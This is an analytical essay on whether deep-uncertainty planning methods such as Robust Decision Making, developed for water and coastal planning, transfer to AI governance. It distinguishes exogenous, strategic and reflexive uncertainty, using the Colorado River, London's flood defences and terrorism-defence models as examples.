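# Exogenous, strategic and reflexive uncertainty: do planning methods from water and coasts transfer to AI?

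## How planning under deep uncertainty works, and the case against using it for AI

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of planning methods for choices whose results nobody can forecast with confidence. Analysts test a plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for a version that does acceptably in most of them. Water agencies and coastal planners have used these methods since the 2000s, and several writers now recommend them for decisions about AI. An obvious worry is that a rival government or an AI company may change course as soon as it learns what a regulator intends, whereas a river's flow does not respond to an engineer's plans. AI also moves quickly, so a plan that waits for warning signs may not leave enough time to act on them. How much these worries matter depends on how the methods work.

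### Predicting first and testing first

Uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. An insurer with fifty years of fire records faces milder uncertainty. It cannot tell which house will burn, but it knows the rate of fires well enough to set a price. A water agency planning for 2050 has no comparably reliable odds for that year's climate. Disagreement alone can also make uncertainty deep. Two climate modellers may each be sure of their odds, but if the odds differ and the agency has no good way to choose between them, it still lacks odds it can rely on.

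In traditional planning, experts assemble the evidence into a best estimate of the future, and analysts then work out the best plan for that estimate. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, accept that this works well when the predictions are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, they say, the parties can argue about the forecast and never settle on a plan, or they can agree on the forecast and adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

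DMDU reverses the order: analysts start with a plan, often the one the agency already has, and ask in which futures it would fail. They can then ask people who disagree a narrower question: what would someone have to believe about the future to prefer plan B to plan A? In *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, a video lesson on a US government climate site, Lempert and Miro explain that planners using DMDU seek confidence in a decision rather than confidence in a model, which is the aim of the older approach.

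### The steps of Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a DMDU method that RAND, a US research organisation, developed out of arguments about military simulations. It runs a model many times to find the conditions in which a plan fails. Lempert and colleagues illustrate the steps with a case from terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which promised insurers federal help with losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of every size. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew the act, and wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money or save it.

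In the first step, framing, the people involved agree on what they want, what they can do and what they do not know, and sort all this under four letters, XLRM. The general definitions in the table come from RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the 2003 study that set out the method.

| Letter | What belongs under it | In the insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| X, exogenous uncertainties | Factors outside the decision-makers' control that may settle whether a plan succeeds | How likely a very large attack is; how much a future Congress would pay owners who had no insurance |
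| L, policy levers | The near-term actions that make up the plans | Renewing the act or letting it lapse |
| R, relationships | How the factors affect one another, usually in the form of a computer model | How insurers and their customers behave, and who ends up bearing the losses |
| M, measures | The standards by which people rank the results | Cost to taxpayers |

The factors under X are by definition outside the planner's control, and anything she could set herself belongs under L. In RAND's worked example, on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, X included growth rates, population, the resilience of the environment, and the values and capabilities of future decision-makers.

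The argument against using these methods for AI depends on a strict definition of exogenous uncertainty, as uncertainty about something that stays the same whichever plan the decision-maker picks. "Outside the planner's control" is a weaker condition, because something the planner doesn't control can still depend on the plan. A chess player does not control the opponent's next move, for example, but influences it with each move of their own.

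Once the framing is done, analysts run the model for every plan in every future. A future is one complete set of assumptions about everything the planner does not control. In the insurance study, the analysts ran thousands of combinations of values for 17 uncertain parameters. They had little idea how much a later Congress would compensate uninsured owners, so they varied the compensation from nothing to the full loss.

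Analysts next use statistics on all those runs to find the few factors that best separate the futures where a plan succeeds from those where it fails. In the insurance study, two of the 17 factors stood out: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, about twice those of September 11, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. In the runs, renewing the act saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded the opposite, but Congress renewed the act. With their forecasting methods, the two agencies could not represent uncertainty about what Congress would pay, so they assumed it would pay uninsured owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues point out that almost any other assumption would have changed the agencies' answer.

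Decision-makers then weigh the trade-offs. A plan that fails in fewer futures tends to cost more or be harder to carry out, and they have to judge whether the extra protection is worth it, since the computer does not rank the plans. If they like none of the options, they revise one or add a new one, and the analysts run everything again. Analysts also search for futures in which the currently preferred plan would fail, and any participant can propose a surprise to add to the set of futures.

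RAND concedes that these methods cannot prove that one plan beats another in every possible future, but they can support a persuasive case based on a large and well-chosen sample of futures. If a plan fails in 60 of 100 futures, that does not mean it has a 60 percent chance of failing, because nobody has said how likely each future is.

### Regret

To compare plans without probabilities, analysts often use regret: how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. For plan *j* and future *f*, the formula, which RAND takes from the statistician L. J. Savage, is

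Regret(*j*, *f*) = max over *j′* of Performance(*j′*, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*)

where *j′* runs through all the plans under comparison. Suppose a town must choose between a low sea wall and a high one, and the sea will rise either a little or a lot. The costs below, in millions of dollars, cover both construction and flood damage. Since they are costs, the best plan in each future is the cheapest.

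| | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | Cost 20, regret 0 | Cost 150, regret 80 | 80 |
| High wall | Cost 60, regret 40 | Cost 70, regret 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the high wall. It does not require an estimate of how likely a large rise in sea level is. A planner who minimised expected cost would need that estimate, and would build the low wall if the chance of a large rise were below one in three. Using that method, an expert who put the chance at 20 percent would choose the low wall, while one who put it at 50 percent would choose the high wall.

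Under minimax regret, one very unlikely disaster can determine the choice, and members of a group can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give each future. Because of these known faults, RDM uses a looser standard and looks for plans with small regret across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of different parties.

Every subtraction in the table is between two numbers in the same column. The low wall's regret of 80 is what the town would pay with a low wall minus what it would pay with a high one if the sea rose by a large amount. This assumes that the sea would rise by the same amount whichever wall the town built, which is a safe assumption for a sea wall.

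### Adaptive plans and signposts

The town could also build the low wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one, watch the tide gauge, and add height if the water reaches a certain mark. This is an adaptive plan, which consists of first steps, signals to watch, and further steps to take if the signals appear. The mark on the gauge is a signpost, a measured signal for planners to change course. Suppose the stronger foundations add 10 to the cost of the low wall, and the whole plan costs 85 if the sea rises a lot. The plan's regret is then 10 if the sea rises a little and 15 if it rises a lot, so it beats both fixed plans on minimax regret.

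Lempert and colleagues report such a gain for a Southern California water agency, whose plan missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of 200 futures, but in only about 30 when regular checks and corrections were added. RAND calls adaptive strategies the most common means of achieving robustness. Its analysts write them into the model as rules that begin with a set of actions, track one or more trends, and prescribe new actions based on those trends. A company follows a simple version when it launches a product in a test market and expands distribution only if the product sells.

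The plan depends on the town adding the extra height in time. Lead time is the time needed to decide on a response and put it in place after a signpost appears. If the town's lead time is longer than the gap between the mark on the gauge and the first serious flood, the town pays for the stronger foundations and still suffers the flood. If the sea rises a lot, its cost is then at least 160 and its regret at least 90, which is worse than if it had built only the low wall.

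RAND also warns that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive in order to put off a hard choice, and that they sometimes win concessions from others by looking inflexible.

### Where planners have used the methods

RAND says it uses RDM in water resources planning, energy and coastal resilience. Lempert and colleagues add flood risk management and national defence, and wrote in 2013 that many water agencies had begun to build the method into their planning. In *Understanding Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a report for the California council that oversees the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta, Wallace, Wainger and colleagues (2024) found that the state's Department of Water Resources was already using parts of the approach. They think the effort can be worthwhile for decisions that are complex, costly and difficult to reverse, but they do not recommend the approach for everything.

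### The proposal for AI, and the argument against it

Decisions about AI seem to fit that description, and several writers have recommended similar planning methods for them. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes using XLRM to organize AI policy problems and searching for policies that hold up across tens of thousands of simulated scenarios. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) says AI regulators face deep uncertainty, draws on climate policy and other fields, and calls for regulation that can start early and respond quickly to changing conditions. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman's article in *Foreign Affairs* advises policymakers to choose a base case and then stress-test their policies against more dangerous alternatives. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National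 Security Policy Process*, recommends robustness and adaptive planning for US national security, which involves many adversaries, though his subject is not AI in particular.

The case against moving the methods to AI has four premises:

1. The methods earned their record on problems whose main uncertainties do not respond to the plan.
2. The main uncertainties about AI do respond.
3. Adaptive plans need more time than AI allows.
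4. The methods work only if futures stay fixed when the plan changes.

The argument's conclusion is that success with reservoirs and coasts gives planners no good reason to rely on the same methods for AI. The argument is a reconstruction from the work of different writers, most of whom were not arguing against the methods and several of whom recommend them.

On this view, the methods have a good record against strictly exogenous uncertainty and little record against any other kind. Rainfall, for example, is exogenous because it does not depend on whether an agency decides to build a reservoir. The claim about the methods' record rests on the fields listed above and on how water planners describe the difficulties they face. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article in a water planning journal, names changing physical conditions and rapid, unpredictable social and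 economic development.

Sullivan and Feldman's *Foreign Affairs* article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), provides material for the claim that AI is different. It describes disagreements about the technology, such as whether progress is heading for superintelligence. It also describes disagreements about whether rivals will quickly copy each breakthrough and how determined China is to beat the United States at the frontier. What a rival does may depend on what the United States does, or on what the rival expects it to do. This is strategic uncertainty, which arises when other agents' choices depend on what they expect the decision-maker to do. Reflexive uncertainty concerns things that a plan or forecast changes by being published, believed or acted on. For example, a government report that predicts a race to build powerful AI might help to start one.

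Complaints about time are the easiest to find. *Rebooting AI Governance* observes that law and regulation often struggle to keep up with technology. Popper writes of a shrinking "time cycle of decision" in national security. Girven, whose team has run 52 sessions of crisis exercises about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), built the exercises around the possibility that AI development outpaces the policy options officials are used to. There are two delays. One is the time the analysis takes. Wallace and colleagues grant that DMDU "can take time to implement", but add that an agency can begin with a simple stress test of the plan it already prefers. The other is lead time, which the town with the tide gauge had to worry about. Under the adaptive plans that RAND tested for the Southern California agency, the agency would check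 its signposts every five years.

The claim that futures must stay fixed comes from how regret is calculated, which is by comparing options within the same future. The town could compare its two walls this way because the sea would do the same thing whichever it built. Suppose instead that a government is choosing between strict and light rules for AI developers, and one of its futures is "a rival country speeds up". To find the regret of strict rules in that future, an analyst compares them with light rules in the same future. But if the rival speeds up only when the rules are strict, the analyst is comparing strict rules with a situation that would never arise.

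A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. Someone who accepts only the first two can conclude that success with water is weak evidence about AI, but the methods might still work there. The shortage of time is mainly a problem for adaptive plans, because only they depend on waiting for signposts. The claim about fixed futures would do the most damage if true, because regret figures would then be misleading wherever other agents respond to the plan. Neither a longer lead time nor a better record in other fields would fix that.

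## What makes an uncertainty exogenous, tested on water and on AI

Water planning involves cities, farms and state governments as well as rivers, and AI depends on power stations and factories as well as on rival companies. The argument against using water and coastal planning methods for AI oversimplifies by contrasting rivers and seas, which do not respond to a plan, with companies and governments, which do. We need a definition of "exogenous" that applies to one uncertainty at a time.

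### The definition

Let X be something uncertain, such as the height of the sea in 2100, and let L be a plan. X is exogenous if its probability is the same under every plan that the decision-maker could choose:

P(X | L) = P(X | L′) for every pair of plans L and L′

Under deep uncertainty the parties have no agreed probabilities to put into this formula, so they compare plausible ranges instead. Sea-level rise is exogenous to a town's choice of sea wall if experts give the same range, say half a metre to two metres, whether the town builds a low wall or a high one.

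P(X | L) means the probability of X if the planner adopts L and the starting situation is otherwise the same. This can differ from how often X occurred in past cases where planners adopted L. Towns that expect high water build high walls, so a survey might well find the tallest walls beside the most dangerous seas, even though the walls did not raise the water.

Comparing ranges is a weaker check than comparing probabilities. A rival government might speed up or slow down its AI programme under either strict or light American rules. The range is the same in both cases, but strict rules could still make one outcome much more likely. If the range changes with the plan, X is not exogenous. If it stays the same, the planner still has to ask how her choice could affect X. A town's sea wall, for example, can't affect the level of the ocean enough to matter.

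Some factors that analysts have placed under X fail this test. One, from the terrorism insurance study, is the share of uninsured losses that a later Congress would pay. Renewing the act would probably leave fewer owners uninsured, and a Congress with fewer of them to compensate might well pay a different share.

### Known physics, slow change and good measurements

An uncertainty can be exogenous without being well understood by scientists, slow to change or accurately measurable, and none of these properties is enough to make it exogenous.

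| Uncertainty, and who is deciding | Science settled? | Slow to change? | Easy to measure? | Same under every plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future ice loss from Antarctica, for a city planning a flood barrier | No | Usually | Past loss only | Yes |
| Next month's rainfall, for a farmer choosing crops | Largely | No | Only once it falls | Yes |
| Water level behind a dam, for the dam's operator | Yes | Fairly | Yes | No |
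| Homes behind a flood bank, for the agency that builds it | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The water level behind a dam rises with inflow and falls with releases, withdrawals and evaporation. The operator chooses the releases, so the level depends on her plan.

How well experts can forecast something is also separate from whether it is exogenous. In *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues trace how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, has handled uncertainty. They note that scientists can project the world's average temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in one river basin. A city's drainage plan affects neither, so both are exogenous to it. Lempert and colleagues draw the same contrast between established technologies, whose cost and uptake experts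 can estimate fairly well, and novel ones. Yet a government that subsidises an established technology will change its uptake, so that uptake is not exogenous to the government's plan, however well experts can forecast it.

Deep uncertainty is not necessarily exogenous either. The IPCC defines it by what experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on, including how to value the outcomes. The definition does not specify whether the unknown thing responds to a plan.

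### Sea level and London's flood defences

Much of the uncertainty about future sea level comes from ice sheets. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet rest on rock that lies below sea level and slopes downward inland. As the edge of the ice retreats down that slope, the ice there is thicker and flows into the sea faster, which can cause further retreat. Some scientists also think that very tall ice cliffs could collapse under their own weight once they lose the floating shelves in front of them. Researchers disagree about how quickly either process would raise the sea.

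Future sea level depends on human choices as well as unsettled physics, because greenhouse gas emissions drive the warming. It is still exogenous for a planner in London, because the choice of barrier has no measurable effect on it. Building a new barrier across the Thames would release some carbon dioxide, but far too little to show up on a tide gauge.

Planners have made good use of this. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, describe how a new generation of climate scenarios in the Netherlands forced changes to regulations and adaptation plans. Dutch researchers wanted a method that depended less on any one set of scenarios, so they looked for the conditions, such as a particular sea level, under which the country would need new measures. A different scenario changes when the sea is expected to reach that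 level, but not the level itself. British researchers developed a similar approach that started from the weak points of the system they wanted to protect.

Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's long-term plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods, links options such as raising the existing defences or building a new barrier to amounts of sea-level rise. If the ice sheets melt faster than expected, the planners have to decide sooner, but they can keep their list of options. They can also publish the thresholds safely because doing so doesn't affect sea level, whereas a rival who had read such a plan might stop just short of a threshold to avoid triggering the response.

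### Streamflow and the demand for water

A river's flow is exogenous only if the planner measures the water that would have passed a given point had nobody upstream stored or diverted any. Hydrologists estimate this "natural flow" for the Colorado. According to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), natural flow this century is 21 percent below its twentieth-century average. Over the last seven years it has been 32 percent below, at 10.3 million acre-feet a year at Lees Ferry in Arizona. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) In the report's chapter on climate, Brad Udall and Jonathan Overpeck update their earlier work on rising temperatures and falling flows, adding a sharp decline in precipitation that they had not seen before.

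Natural flow belongs under X, although it is deeply uncertain, because no rule for sharing the river can change how much snow falls in the Rocky Mountains. The flow measured by the gauge at Lees Ferry, however, depends on the operators of Glen Canyon Dam, a few miles upstream, who decide how much water to release. A planner who listed the gauge reading as an outside factor would be counting the government's own decisions among the uncertainties.

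Demand for water responds to plans more directly. Utilities have often forecast it by multiplying the expected population by past use per person, and many greatly overestimated it as appliances became more efficient and conservation programmes spread. Some of that error came from changes outside a city utility's control, such as national standards for toilets and washing machines. But the utility also influences demand through the prices it sets, and it may pay customers to replace their lawns.

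Suppose a utility can supply 100 units of water and expects to need 110, so it plans a reservoir that will add 10 and raise bills by 30 percent. If customers cut their use by 3 percent for every 10 percent added to their bills, demand falls by 9 percent, to about 100. The higher bills then remove the shortage, and the reservoir's water goes unused. An analyst who treats demand as exogenous will miss this and recommend building the reservoir.

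The same happens on the Colorado. *Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal* (Yu, Pineda and Peterson, 2026) cites experts who said the government's plan could lead to higher water prices, more groundwater pumping and unplanted fields. Each of those would change how much river water people want. The remedy is fairly simple in principle. The analyst keeps weather under X, along with population if the plan has little effect on it, and models how customers respond to prices. Since she is unsure how strong that response is, she has to vary its strength as well.

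### What people build behind a levee

A flood plan can change how much people build on land that floods, but not how much rain falls. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood protection encourages people to settle on land that can still flood. Researchers call this the levee effect, after the embankments that keep a river in its channel. Once a levee stops the small floods, the land behind it seems safe and people build homes there. A flood too large for the levee then does more damage than it would have done to empty fields.

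Growth behind a levee does not prove that the levee caused it, since authorities tend to protect places that are already populated and that they expect to grow. A convincing study needs to compare growth on the protected land before and after construction with growth over the same years on similar land that stayed unprotected. In London, for example, developers rebuilt much of Docklands, the old port area, after the Thames Barrier came into use in the 1980s. But the docks had closed and the government was promoting the area, so it is hard to say how much of the growth would have happened without the barrier.

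Even a strong levee effect may not change which plan is best. In the earlier sea-wall example, the high wall costs 60 to build and allows 10 of damage if the sea rises a lot. Suppose its protection attracts new homes, so that the same flood does more damage. Under minimax regret, the high wall remains the better choice until that damage passes 50, five times the original figure. At 50, construction and damage total 110 for the high wall and 150 for the low wall, so the low wall's largest regret has fallen to 40, equal to the high wall's. This calculation ignores the value of the new homes to the people living in them. The comparison is still fair because the sea rises by the same amount in both cases and only the number of homes differs.

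Hydrologists describe a similar reservoir effect for drought. A new reservoir ends minor shortages, and cities and farms then grow until they depend on the extra water, which leaves them with less slack in a long drought. The Colorado basin partly fits this description. More than 40 million people rely on the river and its two huge reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and Yu and colleagues list decades of overuse among the causes of the present shortage, alongside drought and rising temperatures. But part of the problem is older than either reservoir, because a 1922 agreement promised more water than the river now provides.

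Both effects are cases of reflexive uncertainty, because building the levee or the reservoir changes the losses that planners wanted to prevent. They are relatively mild cases, because homeowners and farmers respond one by one over many years, and few are trying to outguess the planning agency. An agency that counts new homes can see the change coming and may be able to restrict building.

### Bargaining over the Colorado River

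Other water users do try to anticipate the planner and one another. Seven states share the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, has worked with all seven on an RDM study of ways to make the basin less vulnerable, which Lempert and colleagues count among the successes of DMDU. Such a study can show that the basin needs to use less water in dry futures, but someone still has to give up that water, and the states have failed for years to agree on who.

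What a state will accept is a strategic uncertainty because it depends on what the state expects from the other states, and on what it expects the federal government or the courts to do if the talks fail. According to *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026), the Bureau announced in June 2026 that it would impose a ten-year plan unless the states reached a deal. Each state could then compare any offer with the plan it would get if there were no deal.

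The Bureau published its proposal at the end of July. It could force the Lower Basin to cut its water use by up to 3 million acre-feet a year through 2036, about as much as Arizona and Nevada receive together. The Upper Basin faced no mandatory cuts for now. That difference probably gave the Upper Basin states less reason to offer water in a deal, though the states had already been deadlocked for years.

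The Interior Department (2026), to which the Bureau belongs, issued its final decision on 21 August. Nevada's governor filed the first lawsuit against the plan within three days (Snider 2026, *Nevada launches legal war over Trump's Colorado River plan*). The states' old agreements expired on 1 October (Winslow 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*). Arizona, which faces the deepest near-term cuts, then joined Nevada's case (Heath 2026, *Drawing a line in the sand*). By 6 November the federal government had asked for more time to respond (Klepp 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

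Meanwhile, the three Lower Basin states were working on their own deal. The federal proposal divides half of the cuts using a scheme those states had already developed, and the priority of each user's water rights affects the rest. California's rights are generally stronger than those of the canal that supplies Arizona's cities, so Arizona has more to gain from replacing the federal plan. The deal stalled in November because California's water agencies could not agree on how to cut their own use (Hager, 2026, *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks*). By 4 December a draft had reached the federal government, although major farm and city agencies in California still disagreed about the cuts (Hager, 2026, *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains*).

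Nobody knows whether California's agencies will agree or what the courts will decide. In KUER's *‘Everybody loses’ if Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court, experts say* (2026), Anne Castle, a former chair of the Upper Colorado River Commission, calls it "very risky business" to leave important questions about the river to nine Supreme Court justices who know little about it. The Colorado River Research Group writes that the basin's governance has collapsed and that judges' decisions are replacing bargaining between states.

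It would be unfair to blame the RDM study for this, since it was meant to find ways of reducing shortages, and a better analysis might not have produced a deal either. But the basin is a poor example of a planning problem in which only nature is uncertain. The final federal plan allows for this by setting a framework for ten years but detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028. The Interior Department says it kept the flexibility to respond both to continued drought and to voluntary actions and joint recommendations by the states. Planners can therefore monitor agreements as well as snow under an adaptive plan. But unlike snow, the states can anticipate that their behaviour will influence the next set of rules, and may act accordingly.

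Research on adaptive planning has the same weakness. Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers in depth and found that dealing with many actors, who have different values and work at different scales, remains a challenge. They recommend more work on how these actors change in response to one another, although some studies already model several water users as players in a game. So the claim that these methods succeeded on problems that do not respond to plans is roughly right for the sea and the snow, but wrong for water planning as a whole. Demand, new building and political bargains all respond to plans, and the methods have a weaker record on these problems.

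### Exogenous to whom?

An uncertainty can be exogenous for one decision-maker and not for another. A farmer choosing between crops can treat the future rules for sharing the Colorado River as exogenous, because the choice won't affect them. For Arizona, the same rules are a strategic uncertainty. The Interior Department writes the rules when the states cannot agree, so for the department they are largely a policy lever.

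Emissions are a similar case. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, used four emissions scenarios, and in three of them, policy choices reduced emissions. Its second report, in 1995, used six scenarios built around exogenous social and economic drivers, without explicit policies. Either treatment can be right, depending on who is planning. A flood planner in London can take the world's emissions as given, but the IPCC's 195 member governments cannot when they act together, because their policies strongly influence the total. Costa Rica, which used RDM to evaluate its pledge under the Paris Agreement, can change its own emissions but has almost no effect on the world's.

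The pace of the AI race is also exogenous for some decision-makers and not for others. A small country will not change how fast the leading companies advance by retraining its civil servants or building a public data centre, so it can test both plans against a fast race and a slow one, much as the town tests its walls against two sea levels. A leading company cannot do this when it decides whether to release a model early, because its competitors may respond by releasing theirs sooner. The US government cannot do it either when it sets rules for those companies, because both they and foreign governments may adjust to the rules.

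Whether an uncertainty is exogenous depends on what means the decision-maker has to influence it, and the decision-maker's size is only a rough guide to that. The Netherlands is fairly small, but it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government can therefore affect the AI race through its decisions about exporting those machines, though not through its decisions about schools. Small actors can also gain influence by acting together, so a joint plan for twenty countries may need different assumptions from a plan for one of them.

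Whether a small foundation can treat the AI race as exogenous depends on what it is funding. Suppose it has $10 million and is choosing between two training programmes, one more useful if AI advances quickly and the other if it advances slowly. The foundation can safely treat the race as exogenous, because neither programme shifts the chance of a fast race by more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

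Now suppose the foundation considers spending the money on a campaign for international talks to slow the race, and that this would also shift the chance of a fast race by a hundredth of a percentage point. If a fast race would cost the world $1 trillion, that shift is worth $100 million, ten times the grant. Treating the race as exogenous would value the campaign at zero, because its only benefit is its effect on the race. A foundation may therefore treat the race as fixed when it prepares for the outcome, but not when it hopes to change it.

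### AI drivers that behave more like water

Some unknowns about AI are exogenous even for the largest players. Whether a given training method can reach a given level of skill, and how much computing power it would need, are facts about the method. No policy changes them, just as no flood barrier changes the physics of ice. Policy does affect how soon people learn these facts and whether they look for a better method. An earthquake that shuts down chip factories in Taiwan is even more clearly exogenous.

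Power supply and chip factories are less clear cases. A large power station, a transmission line or an advanced chip factory usually takes years to plan and build. If a new factory takes three years, the number of factories running next year is the same under every plan a government could adopt today, so even the US government can treat that number as exogenous. Many AI plans look only a few years ahead, so much of the physical equipment they depend on is already in place or under construction.

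The resemblance to water weakens over longer periods. Chip makers decide whether to build factories by estimating future orders, which depend on what AI companies plan to spend and on what governments subsidise or forbid. The number of factories in five or ten years will therefore reflect decisions that a leading AI laboratory or the US government can influence today. Sea level, by contrast, remains exogenous for London even when its planners look ahead to 2100.

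Companies can also get more out of existing equipment before anyone finishes a new plant. A chip maker may be able to move some production from phone chips to AI chips, and a company that cannot wait for a grid connection may install gas turbines beside its data centre. These shortcuts have limits, but because of them an analyst should estimate next year's supply as a range and check whether the plan under study would change it.

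The division of chips and electricity among buyers is far less fixed than the total supply. A company can outbid a rival for next year's chips, and a government can redirect exports within weeks. Similarly, the Colorado River's total flow depends on snowfall, while each user's share depends on bargaining. An AI company's share may matter more to it than the total, and that share depends on what its competitors do.

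## Strategic uncertainty: opponents and competitors who respond

Companies competing for next year's chips face strategic uncertainty because each has to guess what the others will bid.

One way to analyse strategic uncertainty is to write down a response rule, which states what another agent does for each plan the decision-maker might choose. For example, a rival bidder might top any offer below $3 billion and drop out above that. A company that knew this rule would know how much to bid. Usually it doesn't know the rule, and it may not know whether the rival will hear of its offer in time to react. For sea-level rise, the response rule is trivial because the sea rises by the same amount under every plan.

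Agents who respond to a plan may be adversaries or competitors. An adversary wants the opposite of what the planner wants, while a competitor shares some of the planner's interests. Two AI companies may compete for customers, but neither wants an accident that would ruin the whole industry. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Most companies and governments in the AI race are competitors. But much of the research on planning against agents who respond comes from counter-terrorism, where the opponent is close to a strict adversary.

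### Concentrating or spreading a defence

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. They found that planners should concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site when the threat is an opponent. Both approaches differ from the common practice of dividing the money proportionally.

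A made-up example shows why the answers differ. Without defences, port A would suffer damage of 100 and port B would suffer 80. The planner has five units of protection, each of which reduces the damage by 10 if placed at A but only 5 if placed at B. A storm is equally likely to hit either port, while an attacker sees the defences and picks the port where he can do more damage.

| Units at A and B | Damage if A is hit | Damage if B is hit | Expected damage from the storm | Damage from the attacker |
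|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| 3 and 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Putting everything at A is better against the storm, because protection is more effective there and the storm won't move to B. It is worse against the attacker, who will move to B if A is protected.

A defender can spread money across several targets without defending all of them. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, modelled a government dividing $675 million among 47 American urban areas. When protection was not very effective for its cost, the best defence against a strategic attacker covered only the six most valuable areas. It covered all 47 only when protection was highly effective.

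Shan and Zhuang also asked what happens if the government cannot tell whether an attacker is strategic or strikes according to fixed odds. In their main examples, wrongly planning for a strategic attacker was no worse than the opposite mistake unless the chance of a non-strategic one exceeded 73 percent. The threshold stayed above 58 percent when they varied the budget, though they acknowledge extreme cases where it falls below half. So a planner who has no idea whether a possible adversary will adapt should usually assume that he will.

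### An attacker who learns before choosing

An opponent may also know things that the planner does not. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate this with an attacker who can choose plan A, with a 0.3 chance of success, or plan B, with a 0.6 chance. A successful attack kills 1 million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding.

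If the attacker can learn nothing more, he chooses B. Preparing heavily for B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, and splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. A conventional analysis would end there, with a recommendation to defend against B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and goes ahead. With probability 0.4 he learns that it would fail and tries A instead, which has a 0.3 chance of success. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

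This attacker learns before he acts, but he does not respond to the defence. The preparations reduce deaths without changing either plan's chance of success, so the defender's actions do not change the probability that he chooses either plan. By the strict definition, the defender's uncertainty about his choice is exogenous. Her mistake is to treat an attack on B as certain.

The example becomes strategic if the attacker can do no research but sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. Suppose the defender prepares heavily for B, the likelier attack. B would then kill an expected 60,000 people and A would kill 300,000, so the attacker is certain to switch to A. If she splits her defence instead, he stays with B and kills an expected 120,000.

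Past attacks can also mislead the defender about which type of attack is more dangerous. In a record invented by Brown and Cox, 46 percent of type A attacks succeeded and only 11 percent of type B, because elite attackers made most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers made most of type B. Both groups succeeded more often with type B: 91 percent of the time compared with 50 for elite attackers, and 10 percent compared with 5 for ordinary ones. If the defender strengthened her protection against A and both groups moved to B, each group would succeed roughly twice as often as it had with A.

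### Whether ordinary probabilities are enough

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who in 2010 defended a method that the US Department of Homeland Security used. The department's analysts multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by the damage it would do. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, a natural hazard or an engineering failure.

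In reply, Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's risk ranking. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so he carries out the third. This makes any ranking the experts produce self-defeating. A different attacker, unsure of what would work, attempts whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed. This makes their ranking self-fulfilling, and Brown and Cox point out that a random number generator would have been just as accurate. Because the ranking changes the risk, both cases are also examples of reflexive uncertainty.

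Ezell and Collins objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work at a realistic scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The letter had also cited a government system for predicting crises, which had a standard of 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that simple models could come close to the standard by relying largely on the recent past, even though such models missed every new conflict and every ending of an old one.

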